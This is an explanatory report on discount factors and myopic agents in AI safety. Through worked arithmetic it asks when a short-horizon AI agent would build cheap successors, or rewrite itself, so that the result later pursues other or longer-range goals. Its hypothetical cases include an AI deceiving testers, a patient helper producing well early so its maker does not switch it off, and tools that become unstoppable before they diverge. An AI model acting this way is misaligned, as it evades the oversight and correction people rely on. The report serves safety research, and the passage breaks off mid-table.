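# Discounting, short planning horizons and the building of successors that later pursue other goals

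## What a short horizon is and why it was thought to make AI safer

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people trade off the present against the future. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that discounts steeply, or plans only a few steps ahead, has a short horizon, meaning that events far enough in the future make no practical difference to its choices. AI safety researchers call such an agent myopic. Many of them have hoped that myopia would make powerful AI systems less dangerous, because the schemes that worry them most take a long time to succeed. But an agent can build things that outlast its horizon, such as a tool, a sub-agent or a modified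 version of itself, and these successors go on acting at times to which the agent gives no weight.

### The discount factor

Suppose an agent will receive the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ at successive steps. A discounting agent ranks its possible courses of action by the expected value of

$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Only the present reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1. The sum of equally weighted rewards may be infinite for an agent that runs forever, which is one reason to discount.

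There are other reasons to discount. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that γ can stand for the chance of surviving each step. An agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at every step, and does not care what happens after its death, will behave exactly like one that discounts by γ. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds the more practical reason that discounting makes training more stable, because it reduces the errors and noise that distant rewards bring into learning. An engineer may therefore choose a γ below 1 without having any view about how much the future matters.

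The discount factor γ determines how short the horizon is. All the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the weights from step T onward add up to $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, so the share of the total that lies T or more steps away is $\gamma^T$. For T = 100, that share is under 0.003% at γ = 0.9, about 37% at γ = 0.99 and about 90% at γ = 0.999. A small increase in γ, from 0.9 to 0.999, therefore moves most of the weight to step 100 and beyond.

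The usual summary of γ is the effective horizon, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 10, 100 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. It is only a rough guide, because over a third of the total weight lies beyond it. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 steps for the remaining weight to fall below 1%. The length of the horizon in time also depends on how long a step lasts. A hundred one-second steps take less than two minutes, while a hundred one-day steps take more than three months.

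Writers use the term "discount rate" in two ways, which causes confusion. In economics it is the number ρ in γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of zero means no discounting, or γ = 1. Several writers on AI use it for γ itself, including Lattimore and Hutter in places and Turner (2022) in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. When Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, define their short-sighted agents by a "time discount rate of zero", they mean γ = 0, an agent that cares only about the present step, but an economist would take the phrase to mean no discounting.

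### Geometric discounting, receding horizons and fixed ends

The formula above describes geometric (or exponential) discounting, in which the weight given to future rewards shrinks smoothly with delay but never reaches zero as long as γ is above 0. A horizon can also be short because the agent ignores everything after a certain time, and it then matters a good deal whether that cutoff is fixed or moves forward as time passes.

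An agent with a receding horizon plans a fixed number of steps ahead, N, and this window moves forward with each step it takes. At time k, the agent gives full weight to a reward at time t if t − k < N and no weight otherwise. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent of this type that keeps acting indefinitely, even though each plan covers only N steps.

An agent with a fixed horizon counts everything up to a time m, which does not move as time passes, and nothing later. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call m the agent's lifetime and assume that someone retires the agent afterwards. In machine learning, the most common fixed end is the end of an episode, a stretch of interaction (one game, conversation or task) whose rewards the training process counts together.

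These horizons differ in whether the agent later sticks to its earlier plan, a property called time consistency. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people lack it: they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later, offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent if and only if the weights it uses at any later time are a constant multiple of the weights it started with. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, while any other change would reverse its choice for some pair of rewards.

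A fixed end passes this test, since the weights on the remaining steps do not change as time passes. So does geometric discounting, where each passing step divides every remaining weight by the same factor, γ. Among rules that depend only on how far off a reward is, geometric discounting is the only one that passes. This result goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves it again in a modern setting. The case γ = 0 is degenerate because the agent has no preferences about later steps, so its later selves have no plan to break. An episodic agent likewise has no preferences about the next episode, and so no plan for it that could be broken.

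An agent with a receding horizon, which always plans the same number of steps ahead, can put off collecting a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that looks two steps ahead. At each step it can collect a reward or move on, and the reward grows with waiting: 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one move, 3/4 after two, and so on. At the start the agent moves on because 2/3 is more than 1/2, intending to collect at the next step. By then it can also see the 3/4, so it moves on again, and it continues this way without ever collecting anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait for two moves and then collect, because 0.9² × 3/4 ≈ 0.61 is the highest discounted reward available. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their example is a worst case. Game-playing programs routinely search to a fixed depth and seldom have this problem, presumably because few games reward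 endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter also note that an agent that foresees its own change of mind may find it worth giving up some reward to commit itself in advance, and an agent that can build successors has an obvious way to do this.

In *Defining Myopia*, Demski (2019) describes an objective by how much the agent's nth decision should value the ith reward. He proposed calling an objective myopic if it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the weight on a reward depends on which decision the agent is making. This definition gives odd results. A hyperbolic discounter, whose weights fall off slowly, like 1/(1 + κn) for a delay of n steps, counts as myopic even if it cares a good deal about the distant future, but a geometric discounter with γ = 0.1, which puts 90% of its weight on the present step, does not. Demski said in the comments that his definitions were too hasty. A more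 lasting point in the essay is that ignoring the future differs from forgetting the past. A system that tries to predict each next item in a sequence as well as it can, and never makes one prediction worse to make a later one easier, is myopic however much it remembers. For questions about successors, it is more useful to call an agent myopic if it gives little or no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon. This plainer definition requires saying which kind of horizon is meant.

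### Myopic training and myopic cognition

All of this concerns agents whose objective somebody has written down. With a neural network, developers instead choose what training rewards, and the trained network may or may not have that objective. "Myopia" can therefore refer to two different properties. Myopic training rewards a system only for near-term consequences, while myopic cognition means that the trained system itself gives weight only to near-term consequences.

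Xu and Hubinger state that the safety argument needs myopic cognition, which myopic training might produce but does not guarantee. They add that nobody yet has a precise account of what myopic cognition is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that much of machine learning searches for systems that score well on some test, and that systems with quite different objectives can earn the same score. In an example he takes from Hubinger, a developer trains a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, which becomes apparent only when someone moves the arrow. A goal that reaches far into the future could go unnoticed in the same way if it led to the same actions during training as a short-sighted one. Experimenters have found cases in which short-horizon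 training produced longer-horizon behaviour.

### The argument for safety

Suppose an agent that really is myopic can give up reward c now to gain reward G at step T. With geometric discounting, the trade is worthwhile only if $\gamma^T G > c$. For a gain a hundred steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 needs G to be about 38,000 times c. With a receding horizon or a fixed end that falls before step T, no G is large enough to make the trade worthwhile.

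Much of what people fear from a badly aimed AI system involves giving up something now to gain more later. A system engaged in long-term deception behaves well under supervision, sacrificing some progress on its real aims, so that it can pursue them freely later. Hoarding money, computing power or influence takes effort now and provides options later, and a slow plan begins with preparation. An agent that will not make this trade has no reason to do any of these things. The argument holds even if the agent's goals are bad, which is much of its appeal, because nobody knows how to guarantee good goals.

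Xu and Hubinger model deception with a single button. Pressing it earns the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses it. An agent that weights the next episode by γ compares the +1 with a later loss of 10γ, and refrains whenever γ is above 0.1. Refraining represents deception because it sacrifices a little reward now for more later, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press. That reliability is hard to achieve. Suppose the −10 instead falls on every agent that presses after step 1,000, and the agent is unsure which step it is at. If it assigns a probability above 10% to being past step 1,000, it refrains, even if it cares only about the current episode.

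The trade-off also depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the gain at step 100 has to be only about 2.7 times the sacrifice, and at γ = 0.999 only about 1.1 times. An agent with a discount factor this high is patient enough for most schemes that fit within a hundred steps.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a DeepMind programme for using feedback to train a model of what users want, then training an agent to satisfy that model. They discuss myopic reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises only the reward of the present step, as one alternative. They suggest that it might be less prone to some familiar failures, because those failures may take several steps to earn reward. With existing myopic methods, a user could teach a simulated body to do a backflip by rating one movement at a time, without being able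 to do one themselves. However, the user has to work out which actions will lead to good results later. This limits the agent's ingenuity to roughly what the user can recognise, and leaves the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

Holtman saw two further advantages in a planner that looks only N steps ahead. Overseers have less to interpret when they try to foresee where its actions lead. And if the designer's reward function assigns the wrong value to an event that can happen only long after those N steps, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety.

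Carlsmith's 2022 report gives the fullest version of the argument and also raises doubts that have persisted. He thinks myopia "might well help" because a short-sighted planner has little time to work with, so it has less reason to deceive or gather resources and is more likely to give up power after using it. But a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, and a horizon that is safe today may become unsafe once systems can do more within it.

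Carlsmith's main doubt is about demand for myopic systems. People and institutions have long-term aims, and they will want machines to run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and pursue political outcomes. He concedes that myopic systems could do parts of this work, including drawing up long-term plans, with humans connecting the pieces, but he expects competition to push the humans out. He also expects that training on tasks with many sequential steps will tend to produce far-sighted systems, though he allows that myopia is a coarse property and may be easier to instil and check for than most. The demand problem seems to me the one without a technical remedy, because customers would still want far-sighted systems even if a method could guarantee myopia.

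In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith compares an AI told to maximise paperclips across all time and space with one told to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today. The second can get more than 99% of what it wants without any destructive grab for power, and an AI that cares only about reward within its episode should be similarly unambitious. This reassurance weakens as episodes get longer, and anyone who wants an AI for long tasks may well train it on long episodes.

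A short horizon does not guarantee safety, even if it stays short. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a method of training on short horizons, treats the horizon's length as a way to trade performance against safety, but warns that an agent that looks M steps ahead can still exploit a flaw in its reward that takes more than M steps to reach. This can occur if the first steps happen to look good for other reasons. The agent then takes those steps without planning the exploit, and needs foresight only for the rest.

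### What the agent leaves behind

Building another agent is one such opening move. Leike and colleagues list creating sub-agents among the failures that alignment has to prevent. An agent may have an incentive to make other agents, possibly unaligned ones, to help it reach its goals. Myopia removes that incentive only when the help comes late. Even an agent that looks just one step ahead has reason to build a successor that is useful at that step.

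Suppose a successor serves its maker well for a hundred steps and then pursues some other goal. If the maker has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards of bounded size, everything that could go wrong after that point amounts to less than 0.003% of the total at stake. If the maker's horizon ends before step 100, it counts no loss at all. Such an agent has almost no motive to plot a takeover a hundred steps ahead, but it also has almost no motive to prevent one by a machine it built for some short-term convenience. The safety argument relies on the agent's indifference to the distant future, and that indifference extends to what its successors do then. Whether a short horizon can protect anyone therefore depends on when it is rational for such an agent to build a successor that will later pursue other goals.

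## A discounting agent that chooses between a cheap tool and a reliable one

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and wants a program to handle its orders. It can quickly write one that will serve its purpose for T steps and then start ordering for some other purpose. Or it can spend more effort now on design and testing to get one that keeps serving the agent's purpose permanently. The agent knows this in advance, and the two programs are otherwise the same, so it only has to compare the extra effort with the losses that the reliable program would prevent. The examples and arithmetic below are original to this report, except where a work is cited.

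### When the cheap tool wins

Let c be the extra cost, which the agent pays at step 0, of making the tool reliable. Let ℓ be what the agent loses at every step from T onward if it builds the cheap tool instead. This loss might be service that the tool no longer provides, or damage that it actively does. A loss at step t has weight $\gamma^t$, so the agent values the whole stream of losses at

$$\gamma^T \ell + \gamma^{T+1}\ell + \gamma^{T+2}\ell + \dots = \frac{\gamma^T \ell}{1-\gamma}.$$

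A rational agent therefore builds the cheap tool when

$$c > \frac{\gamma^T \ell}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose c = ℓ = 1, so that reliability costs as much as one step's loss. The cheap tool is then better once T passes about 22 steps at γ = 0.9, 458 steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,904 steps at γ = 0.999. These delays are roughly 2, 5 and 7 times the effective horizon. A delay of one effective horizon is not enough because the loss continues forever, and its discounted total still exceeds the cost of reliability.

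The size of the loss matters much less than its timing. At γ = 0.99, making the loss a million times larger only increases the critical delay from 458 steps to 1,833. If a step lasts a minute, the agent would refuse to give up 1 unit of reward now to avoid losing a million units every minute forever, if the loss began more than about 31 hours later.

All of this depends on c being greater than zero, and there are good reasons to expect that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats making tools and successors as a special case of economists' principal/agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest. The builder can decide exactly what the successor is like, but the successor may be far more intelligent and may have to act in situations the builder cannot understand. The builder may not fully understand its own goals either. A commenter on *The subagent problem is really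 hard* observes that building AI is itself an attempt by humans to make sub-agents, and that making ones that follow our goals is harder still. The same discussion includes the remark that humans would do considerably better if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. A software agent may be able to do that, so c could be close to zero whenever a plain copy of the agent would do the job. The cheap tool becomes tempting when the agent needs something unlike itself, such as a faster or more capable program.

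The basic idea has appeared before. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, an online post whose author disclaims any expertise, proposes giving an AI an extremely steep discount rate while people test it. One reader replied that such an AI would not care whether an AI it wrote had the same discount rate, so long as the new one did the right things in its first five minutes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, make a related point about agents that rewrite themselves. Someone who cares only about discounted value need not worry about late deterioration, because discounting makes it small. Neither the reply nor the paper separately accounts for what an agent must give up to get reliability, as the inequality above does.

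### Why the danger lies between the extremes

A very impatient agent seldom reaches the choice between two tools, because it will not spend resources on anything that takes a while to earn them back. The most impatient agents are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, even though the inequality implies that they need the shortest delay before they stop caring.

Suppose a tool costs 20 and pays 1 per step from step 10 onward. The cheap version stops paying at step 500, and for 2 more the agent can have a version that never stops. The net values of the two are

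$$\text{cheap: } -20 + \frac{\gamma^{10} - \gamma^{500}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{reliable: } -22 + \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

| γ | Effective horizon | Cheap tool | Reliable tool | What the agent builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −16.5 | −18.5 | Nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69.8 | 68.4 | The cheap tool |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 364 | 968 | The reliable tool |

At γ = 0.9, the payments are worth about 3.5, less than the 20 they would cost. At γ = 0.999, the payments after step 500 are worth about 606, far more than the 2 it would cost to secure them. In between, the agent wants a tool but discounts the later payments too heavily to spend 2 on securing them. The cheap tool is the best choice for every γ from about 0.965 to about 0.992, or effective horizons of roughly 29 to 122 steps.

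This matters for anyone who plans to start with a very short horizon and lengthen it as confidence grows. The first agents would build nothing durable, so they would look safe. Later agents would have horizons in the range where choosing the cheap tool is rational, and observing the earlier agents would not have tested for that choice.

If the cheap tool stops paying at step 50 instead of step 500, no discount factor makes it the best choice. Any agent patient enough for forty steps of payments to outweigh a cost of 20 is also patient enough to spend 2 more to keep the payments coming. The cheap tool is the best choice over an intermediate range of discount factors only when it earns back its cost well before it diverges.

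### When the agent is unsure about the divergence

So far the agent has known T exactly. If the tool diverges only with probability p, the expected loss is p times as large, so the agent accepts the cheap tool at shorter delays. With c = ℓ = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the critical delay drops from 458 steps to 229.

Uncertainty about the date has the opposite effect. The agent must replace $\gamma^T$ with its average over the possible dates. That average is never smaller than the discount at the average date, and it can be much larger, because early divergences raise the expected loss far more than late ones lower it. Suppose a tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of diverging at each step, and so lasts 1,000 steps on average. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, the expected discounted loss is 9.0. If the tool were certain to diverge at exactly step 1,000, the loss would be 0.004. Most of the difference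 comes from the nearly one in ten randomly failing tools that diverge within the first hundred steps. With a constant risk per step, the agent would build the cheap tool to save 1 only if the average lifetime exceeded about 9,800 steps.

A discounting agent therefore has good reason to avoid tools that could turn against it at any moment, but very little reason to avoid one that will predictably serve it until some late event, such as the end of a contract or the day the tool becomes powerful enough to act without its maker. The second kind seems much more worrying to me, because it would also pass any test that people ran early on.

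### Stopping the tool later

A loss that is negligible to a geometric discounter at step 0 becomes significant at step T, when the agent weighs it exactly as it would have weighed an immediate loss at the start. If the agent can stop the tool at that point by accepting an immediate loss of s, it will do so whenever s is below ℓ/(1 − γ). With ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100.

The agent can foresee this when it chooses between the tools, so it builds the cheap one when

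$$c > \gamma^T \min\left(s, \frac{\ell}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With c = 1 and s = 5, choosing the cheap tool is rational if it diverges at step 161 or later, compared with step 459 or later without an off switch. If stopping costs less than reliability, the cheap tool is rational however soon it diverges. An off switch therefore makes the agent more willing to build unreliable tools, but the agent will also stop the harm almost as soon as it begins.

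For the harm to last, the agent must be unable to stop the tool by the time it diverges, or unwilling to pay what stopping costs. It may seem odd that a rational agent would let things come to that. But suppose the last chance to stop the tool comes at step K, some time before it diverges. At that step the agent compares s with

$$\frac{\gamma^{T-K}\ell}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the original inequality with a later starting point. With s = ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent lets its last chance pass if the divergence is still more than 458 steps away. Stopping the tool early would also mean giving up its services in the meantime, which is one more reason to leave it alone. What matters is the gap between the moment when a tool becomes unstoppable and the moment when it diverges. If a step lasts a minute, a gap of eight hours is enough.

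The off switch is also worth less to an agent that will not keep to its own plans. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) criticise theorists for assuming that a rational AI would be time-consistent, and point out that a time-inconsistent agent cannot automatically trust its future self. Consider a hyperbolic discounter that gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + n). Suppose it loses s = 10 units of reward by stopping the tool and ℓ = 1 for each step it lets a diverged tool run. Well in advance, the agent plans to stop the tool as soon as it diverges. When the tool does diverge, however, waiting one step halves the weight of the 10 units, which saves 5 and loses only 1. So the agent waits, intending to act at the next step, where it faces the same choice again. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent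 still has a rational policy. Such an agent would foresee the delays and take them into account before it built the tool. A planner with a receding horizon has a similar difficulty, because a divergence that is beyond its horizon when it builds the tool comes within the horizon later.

### What the loss costs everyone else

The agent's calculation is correct by its own standards, but the tool also affects people who may discount the future less. With γ = 0.99, c = ℓ = 1 and a tool that diverges at step 459, the agent weighs a discounted loss of about 0.992 against a saving of 1, for a net gain of 0.008. Someone who suffers the same loss of 1 per step but has a discount factor of 0.999 counts a loss of about 632. With a factor of 0.9999 the loss is about 9,550, and with no discounting it grows without limit.

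The agent and the person also disagree about whether to turn the tool off. If turning it off means a loss of 500, the agent will leave it running, because it values an endless loss of 1 per step at only 100. The person, with a discount factor of 0.999, values that endless loss at 1,000 and would turn the tool off.

A theorem by Tětek and colleagues limits how much value an agent can lose in this way. Their "impatient agent" chooses perfectly given its discount factor γ, but γ is lower than the correct discount factor, γ\*, which is used to measure the loss. If γ = 0.99, γ\* = 0.999 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 867 out of a possible 1,000.

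A simple example comes close to this bound. At γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps. One option gives the agent a reward of 1 on each of those steps and nothing afterwards, and the other gives nothing on those steps and 1 on every later step. The agent is almost indifferent and may well take the first. The patient evaluator values the first option at about 67 and the second at about 933. The 632 from the cheap tool is nearly three-quarters of the maximum, so that case is bad but not highly unusual.

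Whether these losses should count depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers cared a hundred times less about something 458 steps away, they would have no complaint. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount for instrumental reasons, for example because optimising the distant future takes too much computation. The designers would then care about the later steps as much as ever, but the discount factor would keep the agent from taking those steps into account.

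### A successor with a new goal and a successor with a longer horizon

In the examples so far, the successor abandons the agent's goal, which harms people only if they wanted that goal achieved. But people who hope that short horizons make AI safer mostly have in mind an agent with a bad goal that is too impatient to do much to achieve it. The danger then is that the agent builds a successor that keeps the goal and pursues it over a longer horizon.

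*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and multiplies the value of a paperclip by 0.65 for every hour of delay. Its testers give it an opportunity to steal resources and make ten extra paperclips at once. A paperclip maker that didn't discount would wait, because it could take over the world next week and turn the Earth into $6 \times 10^{27}$ paperclips. For the discounting AI, a week's delay makes all of those worth only 0.00022 of a paperclip now, so it steals the resources and reveals its intentions to the testers. The post adds that an AI with this kind of discounting would keep its discount rate if it could modify itself.

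The reply about the first five minutes challenges that last claim. A geometric discounter has no reason to want a different discount rate, but it also has little reason to make sure the AIs it writes share its rate. Suppose it writes a helper that makes paperclips just as fast at the start but plans for the whole future. The extra paperclips next year don't harm the maker and may benefit it slightly, so ℓ in the inequality is zero or negative. Choosing the cheap tool is then rational for any positive c, however large γ is and however soon the helper begins its long-range plans.

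This indifference has a limit, because a patient helper might spend its early steps gathering resources instead of making paperclips, and the maker would object strongly. At γ = 0.9, ten idle steps at the start reduce the total value from 10 to about 3.5. The maker will therefore reject a helper that is openly patient and accept one whose early output is as good as an impatient helper's. But a patient helper that expected its maker to switch it off for poor output would have a strong reason to produce well at first.

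The reader's five minutes are also too short for the post's discount rate of 35% an hour. At that rate, about 96% of the AI's concern is for what happens after the first five minutes, and it takes nearly 11 hours for the remaining share to fall below 1%. The helper would have to behave for that long, which is still a short time if people are relying on the discount rate to contain it.

Another reply to the post objects more broadly that the AI would accept a plan that produced a few paperclips immediately and destroyed the universe tomorrow. The arithmetic supports this. An AI that expected to make one paperclip an hour forever would value all the paperclips it made after the next 24 hours at less than a ten-thousandth of a paperclip.

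Making the agent more patient improves safety when the successor would otherwise abandon the agent's goal, because a patient agent will give up more now to get a reliable successor. If the danger is that the successor would keep a harmful goal, a different remedy is needed, since people were trying to avoid a patient agent with that goal.

### The conditions and what happens without them

An agent can build a tool that later does harm without being malicious or mistaken about what the tool will do. The agent in these examples already forecasts perfectly, so better forecasting would not help. The conditions that matter are easiest to see by removing them one at a time. They apply to a successor that abandons the agent's goal, and the list notes where a successor that keeps a harmful goal is different.

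1. The tool must earn back its cost within the agent's horizon. Otherwise the agent builds nothing. The extreme case is an agent with γ = 0, which *Open Problems with Myopia* calls time-limited myopic. It gives no weight to any later loss, but none to any later benefit either, so it builds only what helps in the same step.

2. The divergence must come late. If the tool in the example with γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1 diverged at step 100 instead of step 459, the agent would pay up to 36.6 for a reliable one. This condition does not apply to a successor that keeps the agent's goal, because its maker has no loss to postpone.

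3. The losses must not grow faster than discounting shrinks them. At γ = 0.99, a loss that starts at 1 and grows by 1% per step is still acceptable to an agent that saves 1, provided it begins after step 916. A loss that grows by 2% per step adds up to infinity, and no delay is long enough. Tětek and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the reward at each step has a fixed upper limit. In a finite world growth has to stop eventually, and once it does the total is finite again and a long enough delay makes it negligible, so the agent's concern about growing losses gives people only limited protection.

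4. Nobody must be able to stop the tool at an acceptable price once it has diverged. The agent is not the only one who might do it. People with longer horizons will pay more than the agent would, so for the harm to last the tool has to be beyond their reach as well.

5. Nobody must make the agent pay for the harm in advance. The agent gives full weight to a charge at step 0, and a charge of c is always enough to make it choose the reliable tool. A later fine is far less effective. With γ = 0.99 and c = ℓ = 1, a fine for a tool that diverges at step 1,000 would have to be about 23,000 if the agent paid it at that step. Inspecting tools before an agent uses them is therefore worth much more than punishing it afterwards, provided the inspectors can recognise an unreliable tool. The same approach works against a successor with a longer horizon, but the inspectors then have to detect how far ahead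 it plans, and its early behaviour may not show them.

6. Reliability must cost something. If c = 0, a geometric discounter chooses the loyal tool however late the divergence, because even a minute loss is worse than none. An agent whose horizon ends before step T is merely indifferent, and might build either. In the model that Tětek and colleagues use, an agent can rewrite itself in any way it likes at no cost, and they find that the worst case for a perfect but impatient optimiser is no worse with this ability than without it. This fits an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues that perfect maximisers have an incentive to preserve their goals, though *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) cautions that the incentive is not an absolute guarantee. The protection depends on the agent never overlooking a loss, however small, and at γ = 0.99 an endless loss of 1 per step that begins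 at step 2,000 has a present value of about 0.0000002.

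## A nearly optimal agent that rewrites itself

Unlike a perfect maximiser, a real planner has limited computation, so it settles for a plan that is good enough and overlooks small losses. If it can also rewrite itself, a loss too small to matter to one version can be serious for a later one.

### A perfect maximiser that chooses its next policy

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems have a basic drive to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and looked for cases where it fails.

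In their model, the agent acts at each step and then observes something. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The unusual feature is that each action has two parts,

$$a_t = (w_t, \pi_{t+1}),$$

where $w_t$ is what the agent does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names its current policy every time stays as it is. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already respond differently as its history grows.

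The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts by γ. After history h, it values doing w and handing over to policy π′ at

$$Q(h, (w, \pi')) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hwe) + \gamma\, Q(hwe, \pi'(hwe))\,\big],$$

where e is the next observation and hwe is the history extended by w and e. This formula predicts the future using π′, the policy that will actually be in charge, and judges it by u, the agent's present utility function. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that maximises this value realistic.

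The realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and accounts for how changing itself would change its later actions. Altering either feature causes problems. Suppose a chess program submits its moves as text, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, submits the command and stops trying to win. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in place. It is indifferent between keeping that policy and replacing it with a terrible one, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because its future self would otherwise win fewer games.

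By the main theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen in the same situation. The proof starts with an optimal current policy and a possible successor that would act worse after some possible observation. That observation has some chance of occurring, so naming this successor has a strictly lower expected value than naming the current policy. An optimal policy therefore never names it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

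The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that behaves identically but runs faster. It holds however heavily the agent discounts, as long as γ is above 0.

### Errors that grow with time

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but allow the agent to fall slightly short. An agent is an ε-optimizer at history h if the value of its choice is within ε of the best available:

$$Q(h, \pi(h)) \ge \sup_{\pi'} Q(h, \pi'(h)) - \varepsilon.$$

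If a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the start, its expected loss at step t can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This loss is how much less value the policy in use at step t produces from then on than the original policy would in the same situation. The discount weights restart at step t, so the loss is measured from the viewpoint of someone at that step.

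The proof uses the fact that a loss of δ at step t is worth $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent was within ε of the best at step 1, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is at most ε, and δ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the maximum utility of 1 at every step.

Suppose ε = 0.01. At γ = 0.9, an agent can collect at most 10. The theorem allows a loss of about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. At γ = 0.99, the agent can collect at most 100, and the allowed loss reaches that total at about step 918.

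Tětek and colleagues show with a simple example that an agent can lose this much. The agent chooses between working, which yields 1, and idling, which yields 0. Each policy specifies the next one in a fixed sequence. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent works under the first 66 policies and idles under all later ones. The loss from idling is $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$ when measured from step 1, which is within the tolerance, but by step 67 it is 10, which is all the agent could have gained from then on. In general, the loss in this example is within a factor of γ of the theoretical limit.

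The decline is gradual when measured from each step. At step 2, the loss from the same future idling is 0.0106, so the second policy is no longer within 0.01 of the best. An agent whose policy is within ε of the best can switch to one that is only within ε/γ, then to one that is only within ε/γ², and so on. The allowed loss grows by 11% per step at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. Heavier discounting speeds the decline because it gives tomorrow's losses less weight today.

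The comparison between 67 and 918 steps slightly exaggerates this effect, because an ε of 0.01 is a tenth of a percent of the attainable value at γ = 0.9 but a hundredth of a percent at γ = 0.99. If the tolerance is a tenth of a percent in both cases, the agent can lose everything after about 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 688 steps at γ = 0.99, which is roughly seven effective horizons for each.

Better optimisation does little to delay the point at which the agent could lose everything. Making ε a million times smaller delays it by only about 131 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,375 steps at γ = 0.99.

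The limit also applies only to the average loss over possible histories. Tětek and colleagues describe an environment that begins with one of two signals, one of which has probability ε(1 − γ). They write that the agent fails after the common signal, but the arithmetic works only if it fails after the rare one. An agent that gives up everything after the rare signal loses γ/(1 − γ), but its expected loss is εγ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent within the tolerance could have a one in ten thousand chance of losing everything from step 2 onward.

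Self-modification only partly explains the decline. Tětek and colleagues state that an ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself keeps its guarantee at every later step, but being within ε of the best at the start is not enough to ensure this. A fixed policy that counts steps, works for the first 66 and then idles declines exactly as the self-modifying agent does. The guarantee does hold if the agent remains within ε of the best at every step, which is a reasonable assumption about an agent that keeps using the same planning method. Self-modification undermines that assumption because the agent can replace its planning method.

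### Mistakes that do not grow

An agent can also optimise perfectly but have the wrong utility function, beliefs about the world or discount factor. Tětek and colleagues prove that its losses then do not grow with time. The agent is a perfect maximiser by its own mistaken standards, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to it. It never switches to a policy that looks worse by those standards, and its later versions repeat the same mistake but do not add to it.

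If the agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For example, suppose working is worth 1 and idling is worth 1 − 2ε, but the agent values both at 1 − ε. It may then idle forever and lose 2ε per step.

Wrong beliefs can cost much more. If the agent's probability for any set of next observations is off by at most ε, its loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

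The table gives the largest share of the attainable value that these results allow the agent to lose when ε = 0.01.

| What is wrong | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Over time |
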